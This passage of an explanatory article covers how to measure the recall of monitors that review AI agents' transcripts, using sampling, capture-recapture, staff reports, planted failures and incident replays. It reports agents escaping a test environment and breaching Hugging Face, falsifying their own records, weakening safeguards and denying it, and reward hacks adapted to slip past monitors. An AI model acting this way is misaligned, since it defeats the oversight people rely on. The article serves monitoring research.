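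Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, give a formula for the cost when an evaluator relies on random sampling alone. If R is a detector's recall, p is the prevalence and w is the standard error (the typical size of the error) that the evaluator will accept, the number of cases to label is about

n = R(1 − R) / (w² × p)

To measure A's recall with a standard error of five percentage points, the company would have to read about 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.05² × 0.01), or 9,600, transcripts from a large body of similar traffic, which would take 800 hours. The formula for accuracy doesn't include prevalence, and about 280 transcripts would be enough to measure A's accuracy to within half a point, but accuracy is nearly useless when failures are this rare.

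Lawyers run a similar audit after software has sorted the documents in a lawsuit. They read a random sample of the documents the software rejected and call the share that is relevant the elusion rate. This rate can be low even when the software has missed a large share of the relevant documents. Similarly, only 0.3% of the transcripts outside the pool of A and B are failures, but they make up 30% of all failures.

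### Using another monitor to direct the audit

The company can get more from the same 500 readings by dividing the transcripts outside the pool into groups, or strata, and sampling each one separately. C's flags are an obvious way to divide them. Reviewers read all 60 of the transcripts that only C flagged and a random 440 of the 9,820 that nothing flagged:

| | Random 500 | C's 60 flags and a random 440 |
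|---|---|---|
| Failures found, on average | 1.5 | 25.2 |
| Standard error of the estimated total | 24 | 10 |
| Failures that may remain if the random part finds none | 59 | 67 |
| Possible range of A's recall in that case | 47–86% | 37–63% |

The estimate is much more precise because 25 of the 30 failures are now known. About 80% of the time, the random part contains none of the remaining five. In those cases, the company estimates a total of 95 failures, which is close to the true number.

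The upper limit on undiscovered failures, however, rises from 59 to 67 because reviewers have now read 60 fewer unflagged transcripts at random. The limit depends only on how many they read this way and how many failures they find there. Finding 25 failures lowers the highest recall that A could have, but it doesn't show that few others remain. C might have missed only a few failures, or it might be good at finding one kind and bad at finding another.

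The best way to divide the readings, called Neyman allocation, gives each stratum a number proportional to its size times √(r(1 − r)), where r is its share of failures. Given the true shares, this rule assigns about 59 of the 500 readings to C's 60 flags, almost exactly as the company did. Dividing the readings by size alone would assign only three to those flags. The company wouldn't know the true shares in advance, but it could reasonably guess that flagged transcripts have a higher share of failures than unflagged ones.

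### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives each case its own chance of review, with higher chances for cases that look more likely to be failures. Suppose reviewers make n draws, and each draw picks transcript i with probability q(i). Then

estimated failures = (1/n) × sum of 1 / q(i) over the draws that turn out to be failures

For example, the company could make each of the 60 transcripts that C flagged ten times as likely to be drawn as an unflagged one. About 29 of 500 draws would then pick transcripts that C flagged, and about 12 of those would be failures. Each of these failures counts as 2.1 failures in the estimate, while an unflagged failure would count as 20.8. The standard error of the estimated total is about 12, half that of a plain random sample. Reading all 60 flagged transcripts does slightly better here, but importance sampling is more useful when a monitor gives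 thousands of cases different scores.

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, samples this way every day to estimate what share of users' views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which has run for over a year. In daily use, a post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to

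views × (risk score + ε)

The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. The small positive number ε keeps every post's chance of selection above zero, and posts without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median. A language model labels the sampled posts, and human experts check a share of its labels. The estimate then weights each post by one over its chance of selection.

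Using a detector's scores in this way doesn't make the labels circular, because the scores only determine which posts get labelled, and the weights correct for that selection. If the risk models get worse, the estimate becomes less precise but stays right on average. However, labelling errors can bias the estimate. When 0.1% of views go to violations, a labeller that wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless content as violating roughly doubles the estimate.

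Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence of sensitive violations confidential, so outsiders can't check the figures. Although the published measure isn't recall, a platform could use a similar sample to estimate the recall of its enforcement models, because the sample includes content that the models missed. The estimate would be the weighted number of violations the models flagged divided by the weighted number of all violations in the sample.

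### How much importance sampling saves

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), two Amazon researchers, combined strata with importance sampling in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They estimated how often classifiers made mistakes on six datasets and compared each method's average squared error with that of plain random sampling. An efficiency of 2 means that the squared error was half as large, so random sampling would need about twice as many labels to do as well. The table shows some of their results:

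| Dataset and share of mistakes | Labels | Strata alone | Importance sampling alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary data, 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data, 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits, 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The proprietary data are the most relevant to monitors because they contain very few mistakes. With 500 labels, the combined method did as well as random sampling would with about 3,160. At five minutes per label, that would save over 220 hours of labeling. The gain was much smaller on the credit data because a random sample of them already contains plenty of mistakes.

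A company that starts without labels may see smaller savings. The researchers tried several ways of forming strata and varied how strongly the scores affected the sample, and the table shows selected combinations. They also measured all of a classifier's mistakes together, while an estimate of recall depends on the missed failures.

On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Misleading scores can badly distort the estimate. Suppose one of the company's unflagged failures looks so harmless that it has only a tenth of the usual chance of selection. Reviewers have about a 0.5% chance of picking it in 500 draws, but if they do, it adds 208 failures to the estimate.

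Giving the scores too much influence over sampling makes this worse. In simulations, Dobi and colleagues found that their sampling formula worked well when they raised the risk score to a power between 0.5 and 2, but results deteriorated sharply at higher powers. They advise using the lowest power that brings enough violations into the sample.

### Updating the sample as labels arrive

The company can adjust the chances of review as labels come in. Marchant and Rubinstein's method draws cases in batches and uses the labels from each batch to update its estimate of where the failures are. It then adjusts the chances for the next batch. Each label keeps the weight set when its case was drawn.

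In one test, Marchant and Rubinstein estimated a classifier's F1 score on 53,753 pairs of database records, with about 1,075 non-matching pairs for every true match. Random sampling and ordinary stratified sampling each had at least ten times the squared error of the methods that favoured likely matches. With 5,000 labels, random sampling also produced precision-recall curves that they call "essentially useless". Updating the chances helped less when the classifier's scores were already accurate. Random sampling was competitive on datasets where matches were less rare.

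Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) developed a similar approach in *Active Testing*, which updates the selection probabilities after every label. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how wrong the model under test is likely to be on each remaining case. The method then draws the next case to label at random, giving cases with larger predicted errors a higher probability.

Suppose there are N cases and the evaluator plans to label M of them without repeats. If the draw numbered m picks a case that had probability q, that case's error gets the weight

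v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

The average of the weighted errors estimates the model's average error over all N cases. If every remaining case is equally likely to be drawn, q is 1/(N − m + 1), the second part is zero, and every weight is 1, as in ordinary random sampling. With the company's 500 labels from 9,880 transcripts, the first transcript drawn gets a weight of about 0.15 if it was ten times as likely as average to be drawn, and about 9.5 if it was a tenth as likely as average.

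Kossen and colleagues advise against using the model under test as its own surrogate unless computing power is very limited, because a surrogate that never disagrees with the model can't reveal the model's confident mistakes. They recommend a different kind of model or a group of models. The company should also avoid using A's scores alone to choose cases for an audit of A, because the failures that A scores as harmless would be the least likely to be reviewed. The estimate would still be right on average, but it would probably be very imprecise.

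Researchers have since adapted these methods to language models. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) cites three extensions of active testing from 2025 and 2026, and examines which prompts should get more attempts when a model has not yet failed on them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. It samples from a deliberately unsafe model that gives such answers more often, then weights the samples to correct for the difference.

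Both papers are about how often a language model fails, not how many failures a monitor misses. The unsafe-model method also requires the evaluator to generate new answers, so it can't be applied directly to transcripts of past work. Naveed and colleagues found that the evidence on monitoring generative AI in live use came mostly from vendors and other non-academic sources.

### Capture-recapture

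Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed failures from the overlap between detectors. The idea comes from counting wild animals. Suppose an ecologist catches 60 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A later catch of 50 fish includes 40 with marks. Since 80% of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably included about 80% of the fish in the lake, so there are about 75. If the two catches contain n₁ and n₂ animals, and m animals are in both, then

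estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many defects remain after two people inspect a program separately. The company can use it once reviewers have confirmed which flags are failures:

| Monitors | Caught by the first | Caught by the second | Caught by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 50 | 40 | 75 |
| A and C | 60 | 55 | 28 | 118 |
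| B and C | 50 | 55 | 26 | 106 |

The true number of failures is 100. The formula assumes that A is equally likely to catch a failure whether or not B caught it. But A and B tend to catch the same failures, so using B's catches to estimate A's recall gives 80%, which is too high, and the estimated total is too low. C tends to catch failures that A misses, so using C's catches gives a recall of 51%, which is too low, and the estimated total is too high.

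With only A and B, the company would know of 70 failures and estimate a total of 75, so it would conclude that about five were missing when 30 are. Once C's flags are included, reviewers know of 95 failures, so the total can't be 75. Even without that contradiction, estimates as far apart as 75 and 118 suggest that at least one pair of monitors is not independent, though small overlaps can also differ by chance. The three estimates average about 100, which matches the true total only by coincidence.

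With three monitors, an analyst can try to correct for the dependence. One common approach assumes that A and B are equally strongly related among the failures C caught and those it missed. Statisticians measure this relationship with the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (caught by both × caught by neither) / (caught by A only × caught by B only)

Among the 55 failures that C caught, A and B both caught 24, A alone caught 4, B alone caught 2, and neither caught 25. The odds ratio is therefore 24 × 25 / (4 × 2), or 75. Among the failures that C missed, A and B both caught 16, A alone caught 16, B alone caught 8, and neither caught an unknown number x. This gives an odds ratio of 16x / (16 × 8), or x/8. If the two odds ratios are equal, x is 600.

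In fact, x is 5. The assumption is wrong for these monitors, and the estimate also depends on a few very small counts. Two more failures caught only by A and C, and two more caught only by B and C, would have lowered the estimate from 600 to 200. Like a latent-class model that allows for shared errors, this correction can fit the known counts exactly and still give an estimate far from the true number.

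Close agreement between the pairs' estimates wouldn't prove that the monitors are independent either. Suppose the transcripts contained another 100 failures, too well disguised for any monitor to flag. The overlaps would not change, and the estimates would still be 75, 118 and 106, but the true total would be 200.

A random audit avoids this problem, because a disguised failure is as likely as an obvious one to be in the sample. The company can treat the audit as the second catch and estimate A's recall as the share of failures found in the audit that A also flagged. But the audit would have to be large, and reviewers would have to recognise the disguised failures.

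## Checking monitors of AI agents with staff reports and planted failures

A random audit that measured A's recall with a standard error of five percentage points would take the company 800 hours. Companies that monitor their own AI agents have published evidence that takes less time to collect. They compare the monitor's alerts with problems that employees reported, plant failures to see whether the monitor flags them, and rerun the monitor on incidents discovered later. The labels for these failures usually don't depend on the monitor's output, but the failures are not a random sample of all failures.

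### Failures that employees report

In March 2026, OpenAI published results from five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor had read tens of millions of trajectories, or records of an agent's steps. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because of OpenAI's own deliberate tests. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage.

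Reviewers can conclude little from the absence of top-severity alerts unless they know the monitor's recall for such cases. If the monitor catches 80% of them, it would miss both of two such cases only 4% of the time. If it catches 20%, it would miss all of 13 about 5% of the time, so a dozen could have gone unnoticed. Reviewers can use the 1,000 moderate alerts to estimate precision, but not recall.

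OpenAI's closest substitute for a recall figure is its statement that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as some they had not. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), objects that this "tells us little if employees only catch obvious cases of misbehavior".

The company's transcripts show that this objection is serious. Suppose staff report 20 failures, all among the 24 that A, B and C each catch. All three monitors then score 100%, although their true recalls are 60%, 50% and 55%. A fourth monitor that caught only those 24 failures would also score 100%.

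Capture-recapture doesn't help, because a monitor that catches every failure staff report always appears to have caught every failure. If the company treats the staff reports as the second sample, A's results give an estimated total of 60 × 20 / 20, or 60 failures, while B's give 50 and C's give 55.

If the 20 reports were a random sample of failures, a monitor that flagged all of them would have a recall of at least 86%, with 95% confidence. With five reports, the bound would be only 55%. These bounds assume random sampling, so the company needs to know how its staff come across failures. It can also check whether the reported failures are unusually easy to detect. All three monitors flagged all 20 reports, but only 24 of the 95 failures that reviewers confirmed in the full pool (25%) were flagged by all three. A random sample of 20 failures would almost never contain only ones that all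 three monitors flagged.

One argument for the monitor is that it reads the agent's reasoning, and an agent would have to work out how to hide its behaviour before hiding it. This argument has some support from METR, which evaluates AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found access to the reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

But the defence may weaken as models improve. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at controlling its written reasoning, and much better at completing tasks without written reasoning. They also describe a technical error at Anthropic that made rewards depend partly on the model's reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could make that reasoning a less reliable sign of what the model is doing. The defence also covers only deliberate concealment. An agent can make a subtle mistake without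 planning it, and both employees and the monitor may miss it.

Staff reports are most useful when they describe an incident the monitor missed, because a single miss proves that the monitor's coverage has a gap. Companies should therefore encourage staff to report doubtful cases as well as blatant ones.

### Failures that the evaluator plants

OpenAI and Anthropic also test monitors with what GovAI calls synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to include harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take. They check whether the monitor flags these transcripts, and they know the label of every planted failure because they created it.

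Measuring recall also takes far fewer cases with planted failures than with a random audit, because prevalence in the formula for the number of cases to label is 1 instead of 0.01. The company would need 96 planted failures, rather than 9,600 random transcripts, to measure a recall of about 60% with a standard error of five points.

However, the result describes recall on the planted failures, and these may differ from the real ones. Suppose 60 of the company's 100 real failures are unauthorised actions and 40 are false reports of success. The company plants 50 of each kind, and each monitor catches the same share of planted failures of a given kind as it does of real ones:

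| Monitor | Recall, unauthorised actions | Recall, false reports | Recall, real failures | Recall, planted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 25% | 60% | 54% |
| B | 70% | 20% | 50% | 45% |
| C | 33% | 88% | 55% | 60% |

C moves into first place because the company has planted too many false reports of success, even though every planted failure is perfectly realistic. A is better than C only if unauthorised actions make up more than about 56% of failures, and the company doesn't know whether they do.

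The company can still conclude that A would beat B whatever the mix of failures, because A has higher recall on both kinds. It should therefore report recall separately for each kind, which also lets readers apply their own estimate of the mix. This doesn't help with a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant.

Evaluators often base planted failures on ones they already know about, which brings back the bias of the pool. If the company copied the 70 failures it found in the pool of A and B, and the monitors treated each copy like the original, A would score 86%, B 71% and C 43%, the same misleading recalls that the pool gave. The labels would be correct, and no monitor would have influenced them directly, but A and B would have influenced which failures the company knew how to imitate.

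The company can't use planted failures to measure precision in normal use either. Planting 100 among the 10,000 transcripts roughly doubles the prevalence of failures. If A caught 60 of the planted failures and kept its 30 false alarms, its precision would rise from 67% to 80%. The company has to measure false alarms on its ordinary traffic.

### What makes a planted failure informative

Researchers have long tested anomaly detectors by planting anomalies. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, warn against testing only on artificial data, since real datasets are much more complex and idiosyncratic. They want the normal cases to come from one real process and the anomalies from another. An extreme but normal case is not a good substitute for an anomaly.

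They therefore start with 19 real datasets whose cases already belong to different groups. If there are two groups, they treat the smaller one as a source of anomalies and mix a few of its members into the larger one. This lets them vary four properties:

- Difficulty: how closely the anomalies resemble normal cases.
- Variety: whether the anomalies resemble one another or have different causes.
- Frequency: what share of the cases are anomalies.
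- Relevance: how many of the recorded features have anything to do with the anomalies.

Variety among the planted failures matters because a detector that learns what is common from the cases it is scoring may treat 100 near-identical failures as normal. It might flag the same failures if they occurred one at a time. A monitor that judges each transcript separately wouldn't have this problem.

Anomalies are often unrealistically common in experiments. Emmott and colleagues say that they make up 1% to 10% of cases in most experiments and up to 30% in some. In many security applications, the estimated share is between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

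A planted anomaly can also be too hard or too easy. Perini, Rudolph and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Auxiliary Anomalies with the Expected Anomaly Posterior*, distinguish realistic anomalies from two kinds of bad ones. Indistinguishable anomalies are really normal cases, such as a photograph of a product with a defect too small to see. Unrealistic anomalies are unlike anything that would occur in practice, such as a product with an absurdly severe defect.

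Their measure of an anomaly's quality combines two estimates. Let c be the probability that the case is an anomaly, according to a detector. Let d be the density, which is high when the case resembles many of the n training cases. Then

quality = (a + n × d × c) / (a + b + n × d)

The numbers a and b express how common the evaluator expects anomalies to be. For an expected rate of 1%, a is 0.01 and b is 0.99. A realistic anomaly with n × d = 4 and c = 0.9 would then have a quality of 0.72. An unrealistic one has a density of zero, so its quality is 0.01. An indistinguishable one with n × d = 4 has c = 0, so its quality is 0.002.

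Perini and colleagues compared this measure with 12 alternatives on 40 datasets of images and tables, and found that it did better in most cases. The test was probably easier than judging a company's planted failures, because the realistic anomalies were real ones, the unrealistic ones came from different datasets, and the indistinguishable ones were mislabeled normal cases.

The measure is also a problem for comparing detectors, because c comes from a detector. If the company calculated c from A's scores, the measure would reject planted failures that A scores as harmless. A misses those failures, so removing them would raise its recall. The company should have people judge whether a planted failure is realistic, without showing them which monitors caught it.

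The most direct support for planted anomalies comes from Goswami and colleagues' tests on time series, where choosing a detector by its performance on one kind of injected anomaly worked much better than choosing by centrality. But the researchers used true labels to identify good kinds of injection, which the company couldn't do. A distortion in a heart recording is also much simpler than a failure in an agent's work, so the result may not apply to agents.

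### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published information about offline monitoring, in which the monitor reviews an agent's actions afterwards. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80%. It separately tested the monitor it uses during training and found that the monitor reliably detected around 90% of known reward hacks, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

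These figures depend heavily on which cases are used to test the monitor. When Anthropic adapted reward hacks to its training monitor over several rounds, around 40% of those it tested fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh, and concluded that the monitor can withstand a single attempt at disguise but not repeated attempts. The monitor was the same, so readers can learn little from a catch rate unless they know how hard the evaluator tried to defeat the monitor.

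In March 2026, an outside tester from METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of its internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitors could be fooled reliably, even when warned about the attack, and that they didn't cover some types of agent activity at all. Anthropic fixed one of the coverage gaps within 24 hours. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's catch rates above 80%, because those rates are averages and METR was looking for weaknesses.

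Anthropic's figures can't be compared with OpenAI's, because Anthropic reports a catch rate on its own planted cases, while OpenAI reports that its monitor found more than its employees did. To learn which monitor is better, somebody would have to run both on the same transcripts.

### From the flag to a human decision

A monitor's flag is useless if a later step discards it. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted transcripts, but not how often those transcripts reach a human reviewer. Automatic filters can discard some of them first. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated the summarisation and human-review stages, and that it sometimes updates filters without checking the effect on recall.

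Losses at each stage multiply. Suppose the company plants 100 failures across all its agents' work:

| Stage | Share that passes | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor covers the session | 90% | 90 |
| The monitor flags it | 80% | 72 |
| An automatic filter sends it to a reviewer | 75% | 54 |
| The reviewer recognises the failure | 80% | 43 |

The company could truthfully report a catch rate of 80%, but people would act on only 43 of the 100 failures. The stages can also change how monitors rank. For example, one monitor might flag 80 planted failures and another 70. If the filter discards half of the first monitor's flags and a tenth of the second's, reviewers receive 40 from the first and 63 from the second.

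GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report what share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report what share of planted transcripts the monitoring system sends to human review.
3. Report what share of those transcripts the reviewers escalate.
4. Report how long it takes to detect an attack.
5. Make planted attacks resemble the real attacks that they fear.

The company's first three figures would be 90%, 60% and 80%, and multiplying them gives the 43%. The calculation assumes that failures are as common in covered sessions as in uncovered ones. A company that monitors 99.9% of its traffic could still miss most of its failures if they occur mainly in the remaining 0.1%.

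The third figure will be too high if reviewers know which transcripts the evaluator planted. Hiding this from them is hard if real failures are rare and planted ones look alike. A reviewer who sees the same kind of failure five times in a week will probably guess that it's a test, and may escalate it for that reason.

### Incidents that come to light later

Evaluators who use real incidents don't have to judge whether a planted failure is realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues explain that the monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running on these tests. The incident therefore exposed a gap in coverage but didn't show whether the monitors would have recognised the attack.

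OpenAI later tested an expanded monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity through it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems.

This is encouraging, but it is a test on one incident, and OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the system. A system that raised an alarm about everything would also have passed, so the result should be reported with the false-alarm rate on ordinary sessions. The replay also can't show whether staff would have stopped the agents in those 30 hours.

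A second incident in September is better evidence of the system's speed, because the system was running at the time. A model reached the live internet during training, and OpenAI's system flagged the breach within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But more successes like this would still leave the system's recall unknown.

Whether an incident is discovered can depend on chance or on events elsewhere. Anthropic began to review transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on July 23, 2026, and found incidents dating back to April. The models had run without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic usually uses to prevent misuse. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes in a letter that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and that the review began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office adds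 that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

That criticism fairly describes the safeguards in place, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of monitors that weren't running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, says the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The old transcripts could now serve as labelled test cases for those monitors.

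Incident labels can mislead in the opposite direction from staff reports. If customers later complain about damage from the five failures that no monitor flagged, A, B and C all score 0% on those failures. Adding the 20 staff reports gives each monitor 20 out of 25, or 80%. The three monitors tie at 100% on the staff reports, 0% on the complaints and 80% on both combined, so none of these results ranks them.

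To compare monitors fairly, the company should rerun the version of each one that existed before anyone knew about the incident. Otherwise, a monitor whose developers have studied the incident will have an advantage that may disappear when the next failure is of a different kind.

### When the record is unreliable

All these checks except planted failures assume that a transcript shows what the agent did, which was often untrue in the Hugging Face incident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, estimated that the transcripts were missing around 10% of the agents' activity because of technical resets and early terminations. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had also falsified parts of the record, so the recorded commands and outputs didn't match what they had done.

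The investigation itself relied on surrogate labels. The material included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable. The AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000.

An agent's own account can't be relied on to reveal problems that staff reports and planted failures miss. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports two incidents in October 2026 in which agents weakened safeguards during routine coding tasks. One of the agents then wrongly denied it.

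A false record can mislead both the monitor and the reviewer, so they can agree and both be wrong. Suppose the records of the company's five unflagged failures are false and show nothing wrong. Even perfect reviewers who read all 10,000 transcripts would find only 95 failures, and A's recall would appear to be 63%. If there were 100 more failures that no monitor flagged and whose records were also false, A's measured recall would still be 63%, but its true recall would be 30%. A random audit of transcripts couldn't reveal the missing failures, however large it was.

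The company therefore needs evidence the agent can't alter, such as logs from the systems it worked on. Reviewers could compare these logs with the transcripts for a random sample of sessions, including ones that look harmless.

Planted failures keep their correct labels even if the record is incomplete, because the evaluator knows what they contain. But a test that uses only complete transcripts will overestimate recall if real records have gaps. The company could remove a random tenth of the steps from a copy of each planted transcript and run the monitors on both versions. If monitor A flagged 60 of 100 complete transcripts and 48 of the incomplete copies, 48% would be the better estimate of its recall on sessions with similar gaps.

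## Testing and reporting a ranking of monitors

The company has now obtained labels for its monitors' flags in several ways. To find out whether the ranking depends on the labels, it can score every monitor against each reference set. The table collects results from the running example, with each monitor's apparent recall:

| Reference set | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, known only to the reader | 60% | 50% | 55% | A, C, B |
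| Pool of A and B | 86% | 71% | 43% | A, B, C |
| Pool of all three | 63% | 53% | 58% | A, C, B |
| Vote, two of three | 97% | 94% | 45% | A, B, C |
| Statistical model that assumes independent errors | 93% | 86% | 40% | A, B, C |
| Language-model judge, unrelated errors | 27% | 23% | 25% | A, C, B |
| Language-model judge that shares B's errors | 29% | 30% | 22% | B, A, C |
| Planted failures, half of each kind | 54% | 45% | 60% | C, A, B |

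A beats B in every row except the one with a judge that favours B, so ranking A above B looks fairly safe. C comes first, second or last, depending on the labels.

C is last in four of the seven rows that the company can see, but three of those four share the same error, because their labels leave out nearly all of the 25 failures that only C caught. Instead of counting rows to decide C's place, the company should have people read the transcripts whose labels differ from row to row, which here are mainly the 60 that only C flagged.

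Resampling the cases doesn't test the labels. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, repeatedly drew 50 of the 200 cases in each of its seven sources at random and recalculated the ranking of five moderators. The ranking stayed the same in 92% of the draws. This is good evidence that the sample was large enough, but every draw used the same labels. If the company scored its monitors on random halves of the pool of A and B, C would come last almost every time.

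Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to labels. *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026) compared seven algorithms on 690 datasets and found that their order was highly unstable across datasets, measures, settings and random seeds. It recommends using at least 200 datasets, which a company with a single stream of transcripts cannot do.

### Published comparisons that changed with the labels

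A provenance-based intrusion detector records how the programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another, and flags items that look like part of an attack. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) rescored the alarms of such detectors without changing the alarms. On one computer's records, a detector called MAGIC had a precision of 94.4% against one published list of attack items and less than 0.1% against another.

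The rule for counting matters too. ThreaTrace, another detector, raised 994 alarms on the same computer. Its published scoring gives credit for neighbours: an attack item counts as detected if the detector flagged something within two steps of it in the graph, and false alarms that close to an attack item don't count at all. The table shows its precision under both rules and both lists:

| List of attack items | Only flagged items count | Credit for neighbours |
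|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace's own list, 12,852 items | 7 of 994 (0.7%) | 12,847 of 13,690 (93.8%) |
| List used for the detector Orthrus, 46 items | 9 of 994 (0.9%) | 26 of 704 (3.7%) |

By ThreaTrace's own list, seven of its 994 alarms pointed to an attack item, but an operator who read that its precision was 94% would expect nearly all of them to. Switching to the shorter list slightly raises precision under one rule and lowers it by 90 points under the other, so two evaluators who agree on the labels can still publish figures that aren't comparable if they use different rules.

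Moon and colleagues don't say which list is right, and their audit didn't reverse the order of any detectors. They scored their wider comparison of nine detector families only against the Orthrus list and haven't tested whether the order would hold under the ThreaTrace list. The audit therefore undermines published precision figures but not the choice of the best detector.

The order did change in a study of lateral movement, in which an attacker moves between computers in a network. *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) examined OpTC, a recording of simulated attacks on a network of 1,000 workstations. OpTC came with a report of what the attackers did but no labels for individual events. Earlier researchers had labelled all traffic from compromised computers as malicious, about 25,000 connections, although much of it was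 ordinary. Another method found 563 malicious connections by tracing connections back to known malicious processes. Larroche inspected the logs by hand and added connections that this method had missed, which brought the total to 1,359, of which 249 were lateral movements.

He then reran three detectors. The table gives their AUROC:

| Detector | As first published | All malicious connections | Lateral movements only |
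|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | 0.997 | 0.798 | 0.432 |
| Pikachu | 0.990 | 0.860 | 0.507 |
| Euler | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.529 |

Argus lost its lead, and Euler went from a distant last place to a tie for first. None of the three did clearly better than chance at finding lateral movements, the task they were built for.

Larroche also changed which connections entered the test, and the published figures came from three papers that had each prepared the data differently, so the new labels aren't the only possible cause. The ranking also depends on the measure. Argus still led for malicious connections in general on average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, though its score had fallen from 81% to 3%. On a second dataset, where he kept the original labels and changed only the preparation, all three detectors scored lower but their order stayed the same.

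Correcting labels sometimes changes a ranking very little. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of 103 image-recognition models, accepting additional correct answers raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Under a stricter correction, which also removed wrong answers from the answer key, models in the top ten moved by at most two places. The label errors evidently affected most strong models to a similar degree. An evaluator can't assume this in advance, particularly when some of the monitors helped make the labels.

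Even with good labels, a dataset may be unable to separate the detectors. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) held labels, thresholds and scoring rules fixed and compared trained detectors with a very simple baseline, a list of the program names and paths seen during training. The baseline matched or beat the trained detectors on key measures. Only one of the four main datasets had rich enough information for the paper's own, more complex detector to clearly outperform the other trained ones. The company could add a similar baseline, such as a search for the word "delete". If A can't beat it, the ranking of A, B and C hardly matters.

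### Bounding the effect of unread flags

On the pool of A and B, C's precision appeared to be 33%, because the company counted its 60 unread flags as false alarms. It would be more honest to report a range:

lowest precision = confirmed failures / all flags

highest precision = (confirmed failures + unread flags) / all flags

C has 90 flags, of which 30 are confirmed failures and 60 are unread, so its precision is between 33% (30/90) and 100% (90/90). Reviewers read every flag from A and B, so their precision is known to be 67% and 56%. C could therefore be first, second or last, and the comparison did not establish that it was last. If only ten of C's flags had been unread and it still had 30 confirmed failures, its precision would have been between 33% and 44%, which would have put it last.

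The same bounds work for relative recall but are too wide to be useful for a single monitor's recall. If reviewers have read nothing outside the pool of A and B, any number of the other 9,880 transcripts could be failures, so A's recall could be anywhere from 0.6% to 86%.

The company can also calculate how many wrong labels would reverse a result. After the review of all three monitors' flags, A leads C by five catches. This lead depends only on the 124 transcripts that only one of the two flagged. Correcting one label among them changes the lead by one, so correcting six in C's favour would put C ahead. A reviewer who misses a fifth of failures would make about a dozen mistakes on these transcripts. The mistakes would probably affect both monitors and largely cancel out, but they could easily decide the ranking if most of them affected the same monitor.

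### Paired intervals

If the labels are perfect and reviewers have read every flag, A caught exactly five more failures than C on these transcripts. The company also wants to know whether A would do better next month, which requires an interval around the difference.

Since the monitors read the same transcripts, the interval should be paired. Let b be the number of failures that only the first monitor of a pair caught, c the number that only the second caught, and n the number of known failures, here 95. The difference is b − c, and its standard error is about

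√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

The last column below shows the interval that results from wrongly treating the two monitors' results as separate samples:

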